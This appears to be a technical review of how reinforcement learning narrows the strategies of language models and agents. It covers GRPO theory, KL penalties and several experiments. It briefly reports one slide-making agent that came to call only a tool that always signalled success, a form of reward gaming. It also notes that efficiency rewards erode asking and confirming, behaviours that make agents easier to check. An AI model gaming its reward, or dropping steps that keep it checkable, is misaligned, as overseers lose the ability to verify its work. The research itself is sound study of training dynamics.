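Chance plays a part because, in practice, training estimates the gradient from only a few runs. Suppose strategies A and B are equally likely and six of the eight runs in a group succeed. The successes split evenly, three for each strategy, only 31 per cent of the time. In the other groups, one strategy is reinforced more often than the other, even though it is no better.

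Lochab and colleagues simulated this effect with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When one correct output started out more likely than the others, GRPO concentrated on it. When all the outputs started out equally likely, GRPO still collapsed onto one correct output at random. The exact gradient would have kept the correct outputs equally likely, so the initial imbalance came from random sampling, and training then amplified it.

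In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model, a lucky lead doesn't reinforce itself, but chance alone is enough to narrow the mix of solutions. The shares of correct solutions drift at random, much as gene frequencies drift in a small population, until one solution or a small subset dominates. The random term in their equation is equally strong whether or not the agent still fails. In practice, though, this drift should also slow as the agent improves, because fewer groups then produce an update.

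### The rare-strategy trap

A strategy that becomes rare has trouble recovering, because training can reinforce only the runs that the agent produces. If a strategy has probability *p*, the chance that it appears at least once in a group of *G* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>G</sup>

Before RL, the calendar agent succeeded by writing to Dana first in 2 of 64 attempts. At that rate, the strategy would appear in about 22 per cent of groups of eight attempts. At 1 per cent it would appear in 8 per cent of groups, and at 0.1 per cent in about one group in 125. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the expected size of the update to a strategy's score also shrinks towards zero as the strategy becomes rare. When a group lacks the strategy but contains both failures and successes, the strategies that succeeded become more likely relative to it.

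Lochab and colleagues call this loss irreversible once a strategy's probability is far below 1/*G*. In their model the probability never reaches zero, so a lucky run could still bring the strategy back, but training may end first. In their main experiments, d'Aliberti and colleagues gave each training problem eight passes of 16 runs. A strategy with a constant probability of 0.1 per cent would have a 12 per cent chance of appearing at least once in those 128 runs. Their remedy, replay, stores a successful example of each strategy so that the model does not have to find it again.

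### What a KL penalty preserves

The penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the base model, normally measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A coefficient β sets its strength, and training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model, base model)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what a model would look like if training solved this problem perfectly. The best possible model gives each output *y* a probability proportional to

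*p*<sub>base</sub>(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β)

where *R*(*y*) is its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* offers a way to read this formula: the base model supplies the prior probabilities and the reward acts as evidence that updates them.

For two outputs with rewards that differ by *d*, dividing one probability by the other gives

new ratio = old ratio × exp(*d*/β)

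When the rewards are equal, *d* is zero and the ratio stays the same for any β. If the base model succeeds by asking first three times as often as by acting first, so does the best possible trained model. GX-Chen and colleagues see this as a defect, because training never makes an unlikely correct answer as common as a likely one. But narrowing means losing variety that the base model had, and here retention is 100 per cent. For equal rewards, the "mode collapse" in their title is a lack of variety already present in the base model.

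Actual training can end up far from that optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both, using several penalty strengths and random seeds. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single answer, most often 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the base model's ratio, so the collapse must have come from how training proceeded. This is a very simple, single-answer task, but it shows that a KL penalty does not guarantee the mix that the formula predicts.

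### Two biases, of which one narrows

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also analyse training with a KL penalty in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, and they separate two causes of lost variety. In their analysis, a checker scores only a sample of the base model's runs. Successful runs in that sample get a reward of 1, and every other run, sampled or not, counts as 0. The model then moves to the optimum for those rewards.

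Selection bias arises because the sample is finite. The more likely the base model is to produce a correct run, the more likely that run is to be sampled and so to gain probability. A correct run that isn't sampled gets the same reward as a failure.

Reinforcement bias remains even when the checker has found every correct run, because each correct run gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. If two correct runs, A and B, start at 30 and 20 per cent and training removes all the failures, they finish at 60 and 40 per cent, so A gains 30 percentage points and B gains 20.

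Gai and colleagues say that the two biases jointly cause diversity collapse. But reinforcement bias alone leaves A with 60 per cent of successes and B with 40 per cent, as before. It also leaves Gai and colleagues' diversity measure unchanged, because that measure depends only on each correct run's share of the successes. In this model the narrowing comes from selection bias, which is another form of the rare-strategy trap.

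### Small differences in reward

Equal rewards are a special case, and agents' rewards often depart from it. A developer may deduct a little for each tool call or each round, because long runs cost money and keep users waiting. At the optimum, such a difference multiplies the ratio between two strategies by exp(*d*/β):

| Difference in reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 2.7 |
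| 0.01 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 148 | about 10<sup>43</sup> |

Suppose the calendar agent loses 0.05 of reward per round, and asking first takes two more rounds than acting first, so it earns 0.1 less. If the base model asks first three times as often as it acts first, then at β = 0.02 the optimal agent acts first about 49 times as often as it asks. A penalty meant to save a little time has nearly eliminated the strategy that the base model preferred. Asking and confirming make an agent easier to check, but they also take extra rounds, so rewarding efficiency is likely to make them less common.

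A plain pass/fail reward can produce the same kind of difference. For example, asking first might succeed 95 per cent of the time, because some users never reply, and acting first 85 per cent of the time, because the calendar service sometimes rejects a change. The agent controls neither cause of failure, so only the average reward for each choice matters. Asking averages 0.95 and acting 0.85, so the difference is again 0.1, but now favours asking. Here the agent loses variety but becomes more reliable.

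Unequal rewards also make training favour one strategy even when no attempts fail. With A at 60 per cent, B at 40 per cent and no failures, the gradient equation gives a rate of zero if the rewards are equal. If A earns 1 and B earns 0.9, the rate is 0.048, almost as high as in the first example, where half the attempts failed.

GRPO can magnify the difference further. Suppose all eight runs succeed, but three are longer and score 0.9 instead of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the five shorter runs an advantage of +0.77 and the three longer ones −1.29, the same as if the longer runs had failed outright. A penalty of 0.01 would give almost the same numbers, because the division removes the scale of the difference. The exponential formula uses raw rewards, so it can understate how strongly GRPO reacts to a small difference in reward.

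*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same optimum to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse, since every action the base model could take keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but it offers little protection when the ratio is 10<sup>43</sup> to one. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) notes that without the penalty, training encourages the model to put all its probability on the highest-reward response.

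A stronger penalty would help, but it can lower performance. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives 0.001 as the default β for its GRPO recipe. Raising β to 0.1 reduced the model's performance by more than five percentage points compared with GRPO. *SAGE* (2026) describes a prominent line of work that instead weakens or removes the penalty to widen the range of solutions, often resulting in unstable training, exploited rewards or lower accuracy on a single attempt. The formula gives no reason to expect a weaker penalty to help rare strategies when rewards are exactly equal, and it predicts that the highest-scoring strategy will dominate more when rewards differ slightly.

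### What the theory omits

These results describe a few options on one task, and the gradient result also leaves out the limits that GRPO places on each update. Real training stops after a set number of updates, or when the developer is satisfied with the success rate, and may still be far from the limit of the gradient equation or the optimum of the KL objective. The formulas give a direction and an end point, but they do not predict how much variety an agent will have when its training stops.

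Long runs are a harder problem for the gradient model, which treats a strategy as a single option with its own score. An agent has no such score for asking first. Its probability of asking first is the total probability of all the runs in which it does so, and each of those runs may contain hundreds of choices of words and tools, which GRPO reinforces together. Sinha and colleagues also assume that the reward arrives only at the end, and leave rewards during a run, such as those for good clarifying questions, to future work.

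A language model uses the same weights across tasks, so an agent that learns to ask first about Dana's meeting may become more likely to ask first about a dentist appointment. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) models this by giving each problem its own preferences plus a bias that all problems share, so that problems can collapse together. It studies training in which the model's own answers supply the reward, so its results don't directly apply to pass/fail rewards. Sharing weights could also preserve a strategy. An agent that rarely writes to the other person first when it moves a meeting may do so often when it plans a dinner, and success at dinners could keep the strategy available for meetings.

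## Evidence that strategies narrow during reinforcement learning

In theory, RL can preserve an agent's mix of strategies or reduce it to one, depending on how rewards differ and how long training lasts, so only experiments can show how much variety real training removes. The best-controlled experiments use short answers that a program can sort. Experiments on agents are closer to what a monitor handles, but most track one habit, such as whether the agent uses a tool, instead of counting the strategies in its successful runs.

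Training is partly meant to eliminate strategies that fail more often or use more resources than the alternatives, so a fall in variety is not always harmful.

### ModeBench before and after training

In October 2026, d'Aliberti and colleagues published ModeBench, a benchmark of single-answer problems that each have several correct solutions. It covers five domains.

| Domain | What the model has to produce | What counts as a different solution | Average known solutions |
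|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the blank points of a small graph, with no two linked points alike | A different colouring | 6.3 |
| Countdown | A calculation that turns given numbers into a target | A different calculation, ignoring the order of terms | 4.5 |
| Python | A one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | A different set of four divisors | 229 |
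| MathIR | Steps from a menu that solve an equation for *x* | A different series of intermediate equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits | A different set of ingredients | 18 |

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on one domain at a time, using GRPO and two similar algorithms. Dr. GRPO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL gives successes more weight when they are rare. Each training run made eight passes through 384 problems, and the researchers repeated it with five random seeds. They then compared the trained models with the starting model on 128 other problems.

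Pairwise diversity was lower after training in 14 of the 15 combinations of domain and method. In Python, the starting model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, that number was as low as 22.

Smaller models lost more diversity. Pairwise diversity, averaged over the domains where it could be measured, fell by about 99 per cent in Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 51 to 65 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-1B. To check that the fall was not due to a change in which problems qualified for the average, the researchers drew 64 new answers to each graph-colouring and PantryPlan problem and kept only the problems that a model solved at least twice both before and after training. Dr. GRPO reduced diversity in all 30 training runs.

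Some of the lost variety was probably guesswork. On PantryPlan, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a pairwise diversity of 0.91 before training. The model answers with six binary digits, one for each ingredient, and about 18 of the 64 possible answers are correct. Blind guessing would succeed 28 per cent of the time, with a pairwise diversity of about 0.94. After Dr. GRPO, the model's diversity fell to zero, and it was still below 0.1 when the learning rate was a quarter as high. Diversity did collapse, but much of what disappeared may have been chance rather than methods the model knew.

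Correct answers in ModeBench all earn the same reward, but some may be harder to get right than others. One Python problem uses the numbers 18, 82, 91 and 93, which allow 32 correct sets of divisors. A function that returns the smallest divisor of each number gives 2, 2, 7 and 3. A function that divides each number by its smallest divisor gives 9, 41, 13 and 31. The second function needs an extra operation, so the model may get it wrong more often, and training could drop it for that reason. ModeBench cannot test this directly, because wrong answers have no solution label. d'Aliberti and colleagues also caution that counting solutions does not measure their worth.

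These experiments come closest to a clean before-and-after test, but they used small models that returned only a final answer, without written reasoning or tools.

### Seven frontier models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also gave ModeBench to seven frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average effective number of solutions, calculated from pairwise diversity, ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the hardest graph-colouring problems in this test, all 1,024 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, and 95 per cent of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. An even spread over the correct colourings would have made about 19 per cent identical. More attempts helped little. In 512 attempts at each Python problem, the same model found fewer than four solutions on average, out of several hundred.

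RL may have caused this, but the results cannot show it, because each model went through several stages of training and the researchers had no access to earlier versions. Small untrained models are often more varied, but they also fail far more often, so comparing against them is not a substitute for comparing against earlier versions. A capable model might colour a graph by giving each point the lowest-numbered colour that works. It would then produce the same colouring every time, whether it learned the procedure in pre-training, SFT or RL.

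### Smaller losses in mathematics

Yu and colleagues also measured the same models before and after RL, and found much smaller losses of variety. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 mathematics problems with GRPO and five other methods. They then took valid solutions to problems from a fixed set of 200 and grouped them by mathematical approach. The table shows how much of its effective number of approaches each model retained, along with its accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of problems. Before training, accuracy was 48.6 per cent for the 3B model and 36.0 per cent for the 7B model.

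| Method | 3B: approaches retained | 3B: accuracy | 7B: approaches retained | 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 94.2% | 63.8% | 89.6% | 71.8% |
| DAPO | 91.1% | 64.4% | 88.8% | 77.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 96.0% | 65.4% | 93.5% | 72.8% |
| KL-Cov | 94.8% | 62.6% | 92.3% | 68.6% |
| EP-GRPO | 99.9% | 61.4% | 96.2% | 73.2% |
| GTPO | 83.7% | 61.0% | 85.9% | 71.0% |

With GRPO, the 7B model doubled its accuracy and kept about 90% of its variety. The Clip-Cov figures for that model come from a checkpoint saved just before training broke down and accuracy fell to almost zero.

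The difference from ModeBench may be due largely to how long each model trained on each problem. Each problem received eight attempts in total here, compared with 128 in ModeBench. In the gradient model of training, one strategy's small lead keeps growing as long as the agent still sometimes fails, so longer training on the same problems should reduce variety more. Yu and colleagues also trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The form of the answers may matter as well. Reinforcing a six-digit answer in PantryPlan reinforces exactly one solution, whereas a mathematical approach can be written in many ways, and reinforcing each successful text raises the approach's probability only indirectly.

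Each of the high retention figures comes from a single training run, which is not enough to distinguish 99.9 per cent from 96 per cent, or from no loss at all. The figures also don't include the number of approaches each model started with, so some models may have had little variety to lose.

There is some evidence that the missing approaches were useful. Models that retained more variety also tended to solve more problems at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). GTPO retained the least of the 3B model's variety, and its pass@64 fell from 92.8 to 85.6 per cent, while GRPO's was almost unchanged at 93.0 per cent. Yu and colleagues treat this link as exploratory because they had only five or six trained models of each size.

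### Spread to unsolved questions

ModeBench's test problems were not in its training sets, so the narrowing there had carried over from the training problems to new ones. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) tested whether narrowing also spread during training to questions that the model had never answered correctly.

Unsolved questions make a good test because when every attempt in a group fails, the reward produces no update, and a KL penalty only pulls the model back towards its starting point. If training on one question had no effect on others, the model would keep answering unsolved questions as it did before training.

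The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on two sets of mathematics questions, one easy and one of medium difficulty. Throughout training, they counted how many different final answers the model had given to each question so far, and compared this with the count from an equal number of answers drawn from the starting model. The models in training gave fewer different answers on average, even on questions they had not solved. These models solved questions faster than the starting model at first, but ended up solving fewer in the same number of attempts.

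Both arms start from the same point, so the comparison isolates the effect of training. However, it counts answers rather than strategies. Each question has one correct answer, so every answer to an unsolved question is wrong, and ten different wrong answers may come from ten slips in the same method. Giving fewer different wrong answers is no loss in itself, but it can mean that the model has stopped trying the approach that would eventually have worked. That would fit the lower number of questions solved.

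ModeBench found a related loss of variety among correct answers. Models trained only on the easiest level of graph colouring or PantryPlan also tended to become less varied on harder levels. If the same happened to the calendar agent, training on meetings it can already move would make it less varied on requests it has never handled successfully. None of these experiments tests this on an agent.

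### An AI system that proposes research ideas

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-30B to propose ways of improving the training of a small language model. Qwen3-30B wrote each proposal as a single text, without using tools. Other software turned the proposal into code and ran it for 25 minutes on eight processors. The reward was 1 divided by the small model's final loss, a measure of its prediction error, or zero if the code failed.

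At the start of training, 51 of 128 sampled proposals used one of two ideas: replacing one standard normalisation layer with another, or averaging the model's weights over the course of training. After 68 rounds of GRPO, 119 of 128 did. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each round showed no upward trend.

The comparison uses the same model before and after RL, and the shift from 40 to 93 per cent is large. Si and colleagues identified the two ideas by reading the proposals, so they counted only the ideas that came to dominate. They also trained the model on only one prompt, which is an extreme case of training on a single task.

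Chance in small groups is unlikely to explain the narrowing, because an idea with a probability of 1 per cent would still appear in 72 per cent of groups of 128 proposals. The reward is a better explanation, because proposals that followed long reasoning failed to run more often. Si and colleagues suggest that these proposals were more complex.

A failed run loses far more reward than a good idea gains. The unmodified training code reached a loss of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307. The best idea from the researchers' separate search with Claude Opus 4.5 reached a loss of 3.141, for a reward of 0.318. That is a gain of 0.011, while a failed run loses all 0.307. A proposal that good would earn less reward on average than leaving the code unchanged if it failed more than about 3.5 per cent of the time.

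Many of the ideas the model abandoned were worse as measured by the reward, so it was learning when it dropped them. But they may have been better for research, where one breakthrough is worth more than a hundred safe proposals. The model narrowed towards what the developers rewarded, which differed somewhat from what they wanted.

### Agents that stop using tools

Reports of "collapse" in agents often describe problems other than a narrowing of strategies. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes a slide-making agent that ended up calling only one tool, which always signalled success. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses* (2026) describes models that confused the markers around a tool call until they produced almost nothing but those markers. These agents stopped doing their tasks, so the results are not evidence about the variety of successful runs.

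In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) found that an agent almost stopped zooming in on images during RL, while its accuracy improved. The agent, Mini-o3, answers questions about images and can zoom in on part of an image before answering. Its developers had already used SFT and RL to teach it to zoom. The researchers gave it further RL on 1,200 questions about how objects are arranged in space, such as which of two is higher. The share of runs in which it zoomed fell from about 20 per cent early in training to about 2 per cent after 80 updates, while accuracy on a separate test rose from 54.5 to 59.2 per cent.

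To find out whether zooming was worth keeping, they repeated the training under different conditions.

| Training | Runs with zooming, start to end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 20% to 2% | 59.2% |
| No zooming allowed | 0% throughout | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used zooming | 20% to 100% | 59.9% |
| Extra term that keeps token entropy up | 20% to 3% | 62.9% |
| Extra entropy term, no zooming allowed | 0% throughout | 57.8% |

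On these questions, an agent that always zoomed was only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than one that almost never did. Zooming took extra rounds, so an agent that drops it saves effort and loses little accuracy. Zooming still seems to have helped during training, since both agents that could never zoom did worse than their counterparts. However, most of the differences are about a point, and another training run could change them.

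Kim and colleagues suspect that training favours shorter routes to an answer. Zooming disappeared even though they had already removed two obvious sources of such a preference: they did not count runs that exceeded the round limit as failures, and they weighted every token equally so that short answers had no built-in advantage. Zooming also declined in a different agent that had a wider set of tools and answered questions about medical images.

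The tool-use rate is a rough measure of variety between runs. If 2 per cent of runs use the tool, two runs on the same question can differ in whether they use it at most about 4 per cent of the time. At 20 per cent, the maximum is 32 per cent, but the true figure could be much lower. If the agent always zoomed on a fifth of the questions and never on the rest, it had no variety between runs to begin with, and would instead have lost the ability to treat different questions differently.

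Even when zooming and answering directly are equally accurate, only zooming leaves a monitor with a record of which part of the image the agent examined.

#### When a useful tool gets the blame

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) explains how RL can discourage agents from using a helpful tool. It analyses a multi-round version of GRPO that gives every round in a run the same credit, based on the final result, so a tool call that worked counts against the tool if the agent makes a mistake later.

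Suppose the calendar agent makes four attempts at Dana's meeting. Three succeed in two rounds each, with 20 tokens of tool calls per run. In the fourth, the calendar fails to load, and the agent keeps retrying and gives up after six rounds, with 240 tokens of tool calls. The successful runs account for six rounds and the failed run for another six, so the average reward per round is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Each successful run gets an advantage of +1 and the failed run gets −1. The tool calls therefore receive 60 units of positive credit and 240 of negative credit, so training discourages calling the calendar, although three of the four runs succeeded by calling it.

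The total credit for tool calls is negative whenever failed runs contain more tool-call tokens per round than successful ones. Agents tend to retry after an error, which makes this more likely.

In the experiments, agents solved mathematics problems and could run code. When trained with ReTool, an existing RL method for teaching tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B increasingly answered without running code, even as its accuracy on the training problems improved. Qwen2.5-3B, trained with the multi-round version of GRPO, kept using code about as often throughout, but a growing share of its code failed to run.

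Before training, instructing the 1.5B model to use code cut its average accuracy on six benchmarks from 21.0 to 5.5 per cent, so moving away from code was at first the quickest way to earn more reward. With a corrected training method, the same model kept using code, and 87 per cent of its correct runs during training used it. Its average accuracy reached 33.2 per cent, against 28.6 per cent with ReTool. The correction also retrains the model on code from earlier successful runs, so keeping the tool may not explain the whole improvement. Still, RL with ReTool appears to have moved the agent away from a strategy that would have become the better one with practice.

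#### Fewer questions, and the same search again

An agent can similarly lose the habit of consulting the user. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports on agents that must work out which object a user means and can ask questions first. Agents trained with GRPO kept asking questions in every training run, but in one run the agent stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training episodes. Some episodes need two or three questions, so the agent lost a step it needed. This did not happen in every run, which suggests that chance played a part.

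A stable rate of tool use does not prove that an agent has kept its range of strategies. *Long-MDR* (2026), a report on research agents that make more than 75 tool calls in a run, warns that an agent can keep producing long runs that follow nearly identical search strategies. One early choice, such as which person or company to investigate, can determine the rest of the search. The report describes this as a risk and gives no count of strategies.

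Few studies count whole routes. Fu and colleagues found that their household agent took the same route in seven of eight runs after training, but they give no count from before training. Zhai and colleagues report search agents that kept their variety.

### Reasoning before acting

Most agents write out reasoning before each action. Zhang and Zhang (*When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, AAAI 2026) found that this step makes the next action more predictable. They trained Qwen2.5 models with and without written reasoning on ALFWorld's household tasks and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. During training on ALFWorld, the entropy of the action tokens was generally lower when the agent reasoned first.

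The comparison is between two ways of running an agent during RL, not between the same agent before and after RL, so it cannot show that RL caused the difference.

More predictable actions did not bring more success. These are the success rates with GRPO:

| Model and task | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, household tasks | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| 7B, household tasks | 77.6% | 86.8% |
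| 1.5B, online shop | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| 7B, online shop | 66.1% | 72.9% |

With SFT alone the pattern was reversed, and removing reasoning lowered the 1.5B model's success on household tasks from 39.7 to 19.9 per cent. PPO, another RL method, gave mixed results. Zhang and Zhang conclude that under RL, reasoning makes agents settle too early on what they already do. If so, some untried actions were better than the ones the agents kept. But removing reasoning also changes what the agent learns and how long its outputs are, so lower variety may not explain the reasoning agents' lower success rate under RL.

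Their measure can also miss variety in strategy, because it records how uncertain the action is after the reasoning is written, and the agent may already have chosen its strategy in the reasoning. For example, the calendar agent might write "I should ask which day suits" in half its runs and "I should check both calendars" in the other half, and always do what it has written. Given the reasoning, the action has almost no entropy, yet the agent uses two strategies equally often. A researcher would have to count the actions over many runs, each with its own reasoning, to find out whether reasoning reduces variety between runs.

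ModeBench allows such a count for single answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues gave five frontier models the same problems with reasoning switched on and then off. Switching it off raised pairwise diversity from 0.15 to 0.36 in Grok 4.3 and from 0.29 to 0.43 in Kimi K3. Diversity hardly changed in Claude Opus 4.8, and fell from 0.23 to 0.15 in GPT-5.6 Sol and slightly in GPT-5.4. All five models solved fewer problems without reasoning. The effect of reasoning on variety therefore differs between models, and a user setting can more than double a model's measured diversity with no change in training.

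The effect also occurs outside RL. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that models trained on board games by SFT lost variety in their moves, especially when they reasoned before moving.

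## The view that agents keep their strategies and other training stages narrow them

SFT can narrow behaviour too, so some of the loss attributed to RL may have happened earlier in training. For agents, Zhai and colleagues make the strongest case for this view. They trained two copies of a search agent on the same 200 problems, one by RL and the other by SFT. The RL copy's searches were slightly more varied than the original model's, while the SFT copy's were far less varied.

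### One search agent, trained two ways

The agent answers questions by searching ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts it needs. Its only tool returns the paragraph that best matches a query, and the agent has up to five rounds. Half of the training problems are comparison questions, which name two things that the agent can look up in either order. The other half are bridge questions. To answer one about the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality.

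The researchers trained the RL version with GRPO for ten passes through the problems, using a pass/fail reward. They trained the SFT version on one example run per problem, built from a template in which the agent searches for the title of one relevant paragraph, searches for the title of the other, and then answers. They tested each version on 100 new questions of both types, with 64 attempts per question.

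| | Original model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct query sequences per bridge question (average) | 40.1 | 45.5 | 14.7 |
| Bridge questions solved at least once | 77 | 81 | 73 |
| Bridge questions, success per attempt | 36.3% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| Comparison questions solved at least once | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Comparison questions, success per attempt | 18.6% | 27.8% | 39.8% |

After RL, the agent solved five bridge questions that the original model never solved, and failed on one that the original model had solved. After SFT, it solved three new questions and failed on seven that the original model had solved.

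### Reweighting and replacement

Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training runs. RL reinforces runs that the agent itself produces, so it shifts probability among strategies the model already has, towards those that more often lead to a correct answer. They call this reweighting. SFT trains the model to imitate runs that someone else wrote, which can replace its earlier strategies.

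The account fits the theory of RL with a KL penalty, the method used in this training. In that theory, the optimal policy only rescales the original model's probabilities according to reward. Reweighting can also explain why the agent solved "new" questions. A model that solves a question in 1 per cent of attempts has a 53 per cent chance of failing all 64 attempts. If RL raises its success rate to 5 per cent without teaching it a new strategy, its chance of at least one success is 96 per cent.

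The researchers also measured the perplexity of the trained agents' successful runs under the original model, where higher perplexity means less probable text. For search queries, it was 2.07 for the RL agent and 2.73 for the SFT agent. For written reasoning, it was 3.08 and 3.93. RL therefore left the agent's queries and reasoning closer to the original model than SFT did.

They also read the runs on the five newly solved questions. The original model usually found the linking name but then used it badly, for example by rewording its first question. The RL agent copied the name straight into its second search, so it had become better at carrying out a strategy the original model already had.

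### What the query count leaves open

Rewording a query creates a new sequence, so an agent that always searches for the director and then for the nationality could produce dozens of sequences. Bridge questions leave little room for any other approach, because the second search depends on the first. Comparison questions allow at least two orders, but the sequence count covered only bridge questions.

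The count also includes failed runs. On average, about 21 of the RL agent's 64 attempts at a bridge question succeeded, and each success can add at most one sequence, so at least 24 of its 45.5 sequences must have appeared only in failed runs. For the original model, the minimum is about 17. The increase from 40.1 to 45.5 could therefore come entirely from sequences that appeared only in failed runs.

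In the same study, about 84 per cent of the RL agent's sequences never appeared in the original model's 64 runs on the same question, which makes it hard to treat sequences as strategies. If each sequence were a strategy, this would look more like replacement of the original strategies than reweighting of them. Most of the new sequences are probably rewordings, or ones that 64 runs were too few to reveal. In that case the reweighting account could still be right, but the number of sequences is weak evidence of how many strategies the agent kept.

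The drop after SFT also partly reflects wording. The example runs used paragraph titles as queries, and each title has only one exact wording. But the SFT agent also solved fewer bridge questions, so it probably lost more than alternative ways to phrase a query.

The differences in questions solved are small. After 850 of the 1,000 training steps, the RL agent solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the original model. When the researchers simulated repeating the 64 attempts, the 95 per cent range was 2 to 8 for questions gained through RL and 1 to 5 for questions lost. For SFT, it was 2 to 7 gained and 7 to 11 lost, so the harm from SFT is better established than the benefit from RL. These ranges do not include chance differences between training runs. The study used one 7-billion-parameter model and one sampling temperature.

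RL also slightly lowered the agent's success rate on bridge questions, from 36.3 to 33.5 per cent. There is little reason to expect an agent to settle on one way of doing a task before it gets better at it. The result would be stronger evidence if the agent had kept its variety while its success rate doubled.

### Imitating one move or several

The SFT agent had only one run per problem to imitate, so its loss of variety could come from imitation in general or from having a single example. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* tests these two explanations on tic-tac-toe and three variants, where a solver can list every best move in a position. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on one best move per position, always the first on the solver's list. They trained another copy on all the best moves, using the same positions and number of examples.

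Some loss of variety is unavoidable when a model stops making bad moves. To allow for this, the researchers calculated the highest entropy that a model could have at a given accuracy. For a position with *n* legal moves, of which *k* are best, and a model that picks a best move with probability *p*, the limit is

*H*<sub>max</sub> = *h*(*p*) + *p* log<sub>2</sub> *k* + (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(*n* − *k*)

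where *h*(*p*) is the entropy of the choice between a best move and a worse one. With six legal moves and three best ones, a perfect player can have an entropy of up to 1.58 bits, by choosing evenly among the three.

Models trained on one move per position fell well below this limit in the first few passes through the data, often long before they played accurately. Models trained on all the best moves stayed closer to the limit. They were often less accurate when they moved without writing out their reasoning, but competitive when they reasoned first.

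A higher temperature did little to restore the lost variety. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of complete games by 0.73 for the original model, but only 0.09 for the model trained on single moves. A prompt can cause similar narrowing without training. An automatically optimised prompt reduced the number of different games the original model played against one opponent from 96 in 200 to 6.

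This supports part of Zhai and colleagues' argument, that imitating one acceptable answer can remove more variety than accuracy requires. It also suggests that the loss comes largely from the choice of examples, since SFT on several answers removed less variety. The study did not train any model by RL, so it cannot show that RL would have kept more variety.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Comparing copies of a model from each stage of training can also show where diversity is lost. The developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, released a copy after every stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared these copies on 15 tasks without tools, from school mathematics to story writing. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage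 of the original model's diversity. DPO (learning from preference pairs) comes between SFT and RL.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

On these averages, SFT and DPO account for nearly all the loss. The training data again seem to matter more than the method. The Think version learned from reasoning written by only two teacher models. The Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint and then had further SFT on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the lost variety.

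RL-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to RL, kept 93 per cent of its diversity, but it may have learned little on some of the tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its variants answered 49 to 61 per cent correctly in one attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the original model. On the same problems, the Instruct version lost 37 per cent of the original diversity during the RL stage, a large loss that is not visible in the averages. It was the largest loss at any single stage apart from SFT, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to a reward that concentrates the model on the dominant correct strategy.

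Other evidence counts against blaming SFT alone. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that in OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, diversity on open-ended prompts fell at every stage, including RL. In *EliteReplay* (2026), the variety supplied by SFT did not survive RL. Researchers fine-tuned a model on a varied collection of correct solutions, then trained it with GRPO on BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries. It ended with 3.0 distinct correct strategies in 128 attempts, the same as a model trained with GRPO alone. A third model, which kept training on the stored solutions during RL, had 9.1. A higher success rate does not explain its larger count, since it succeeded in 52.5 per cent of attempts, against 56.9 per cent for the model that saw the solutions only before RL.

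### Broader searches and different tools

Two reports on larger agents describe changes after RL that could be taken for greater variety. *KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, describes a search agent built by RL from the model GLM 4.5 Air. After two rounds of RL, the agent found 37 per cent more distinct documents in the same number of searches on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, and 8 per cent more on TREC-Biogen, which asks for biomedical reports. The report calls this an increase in search diversity.

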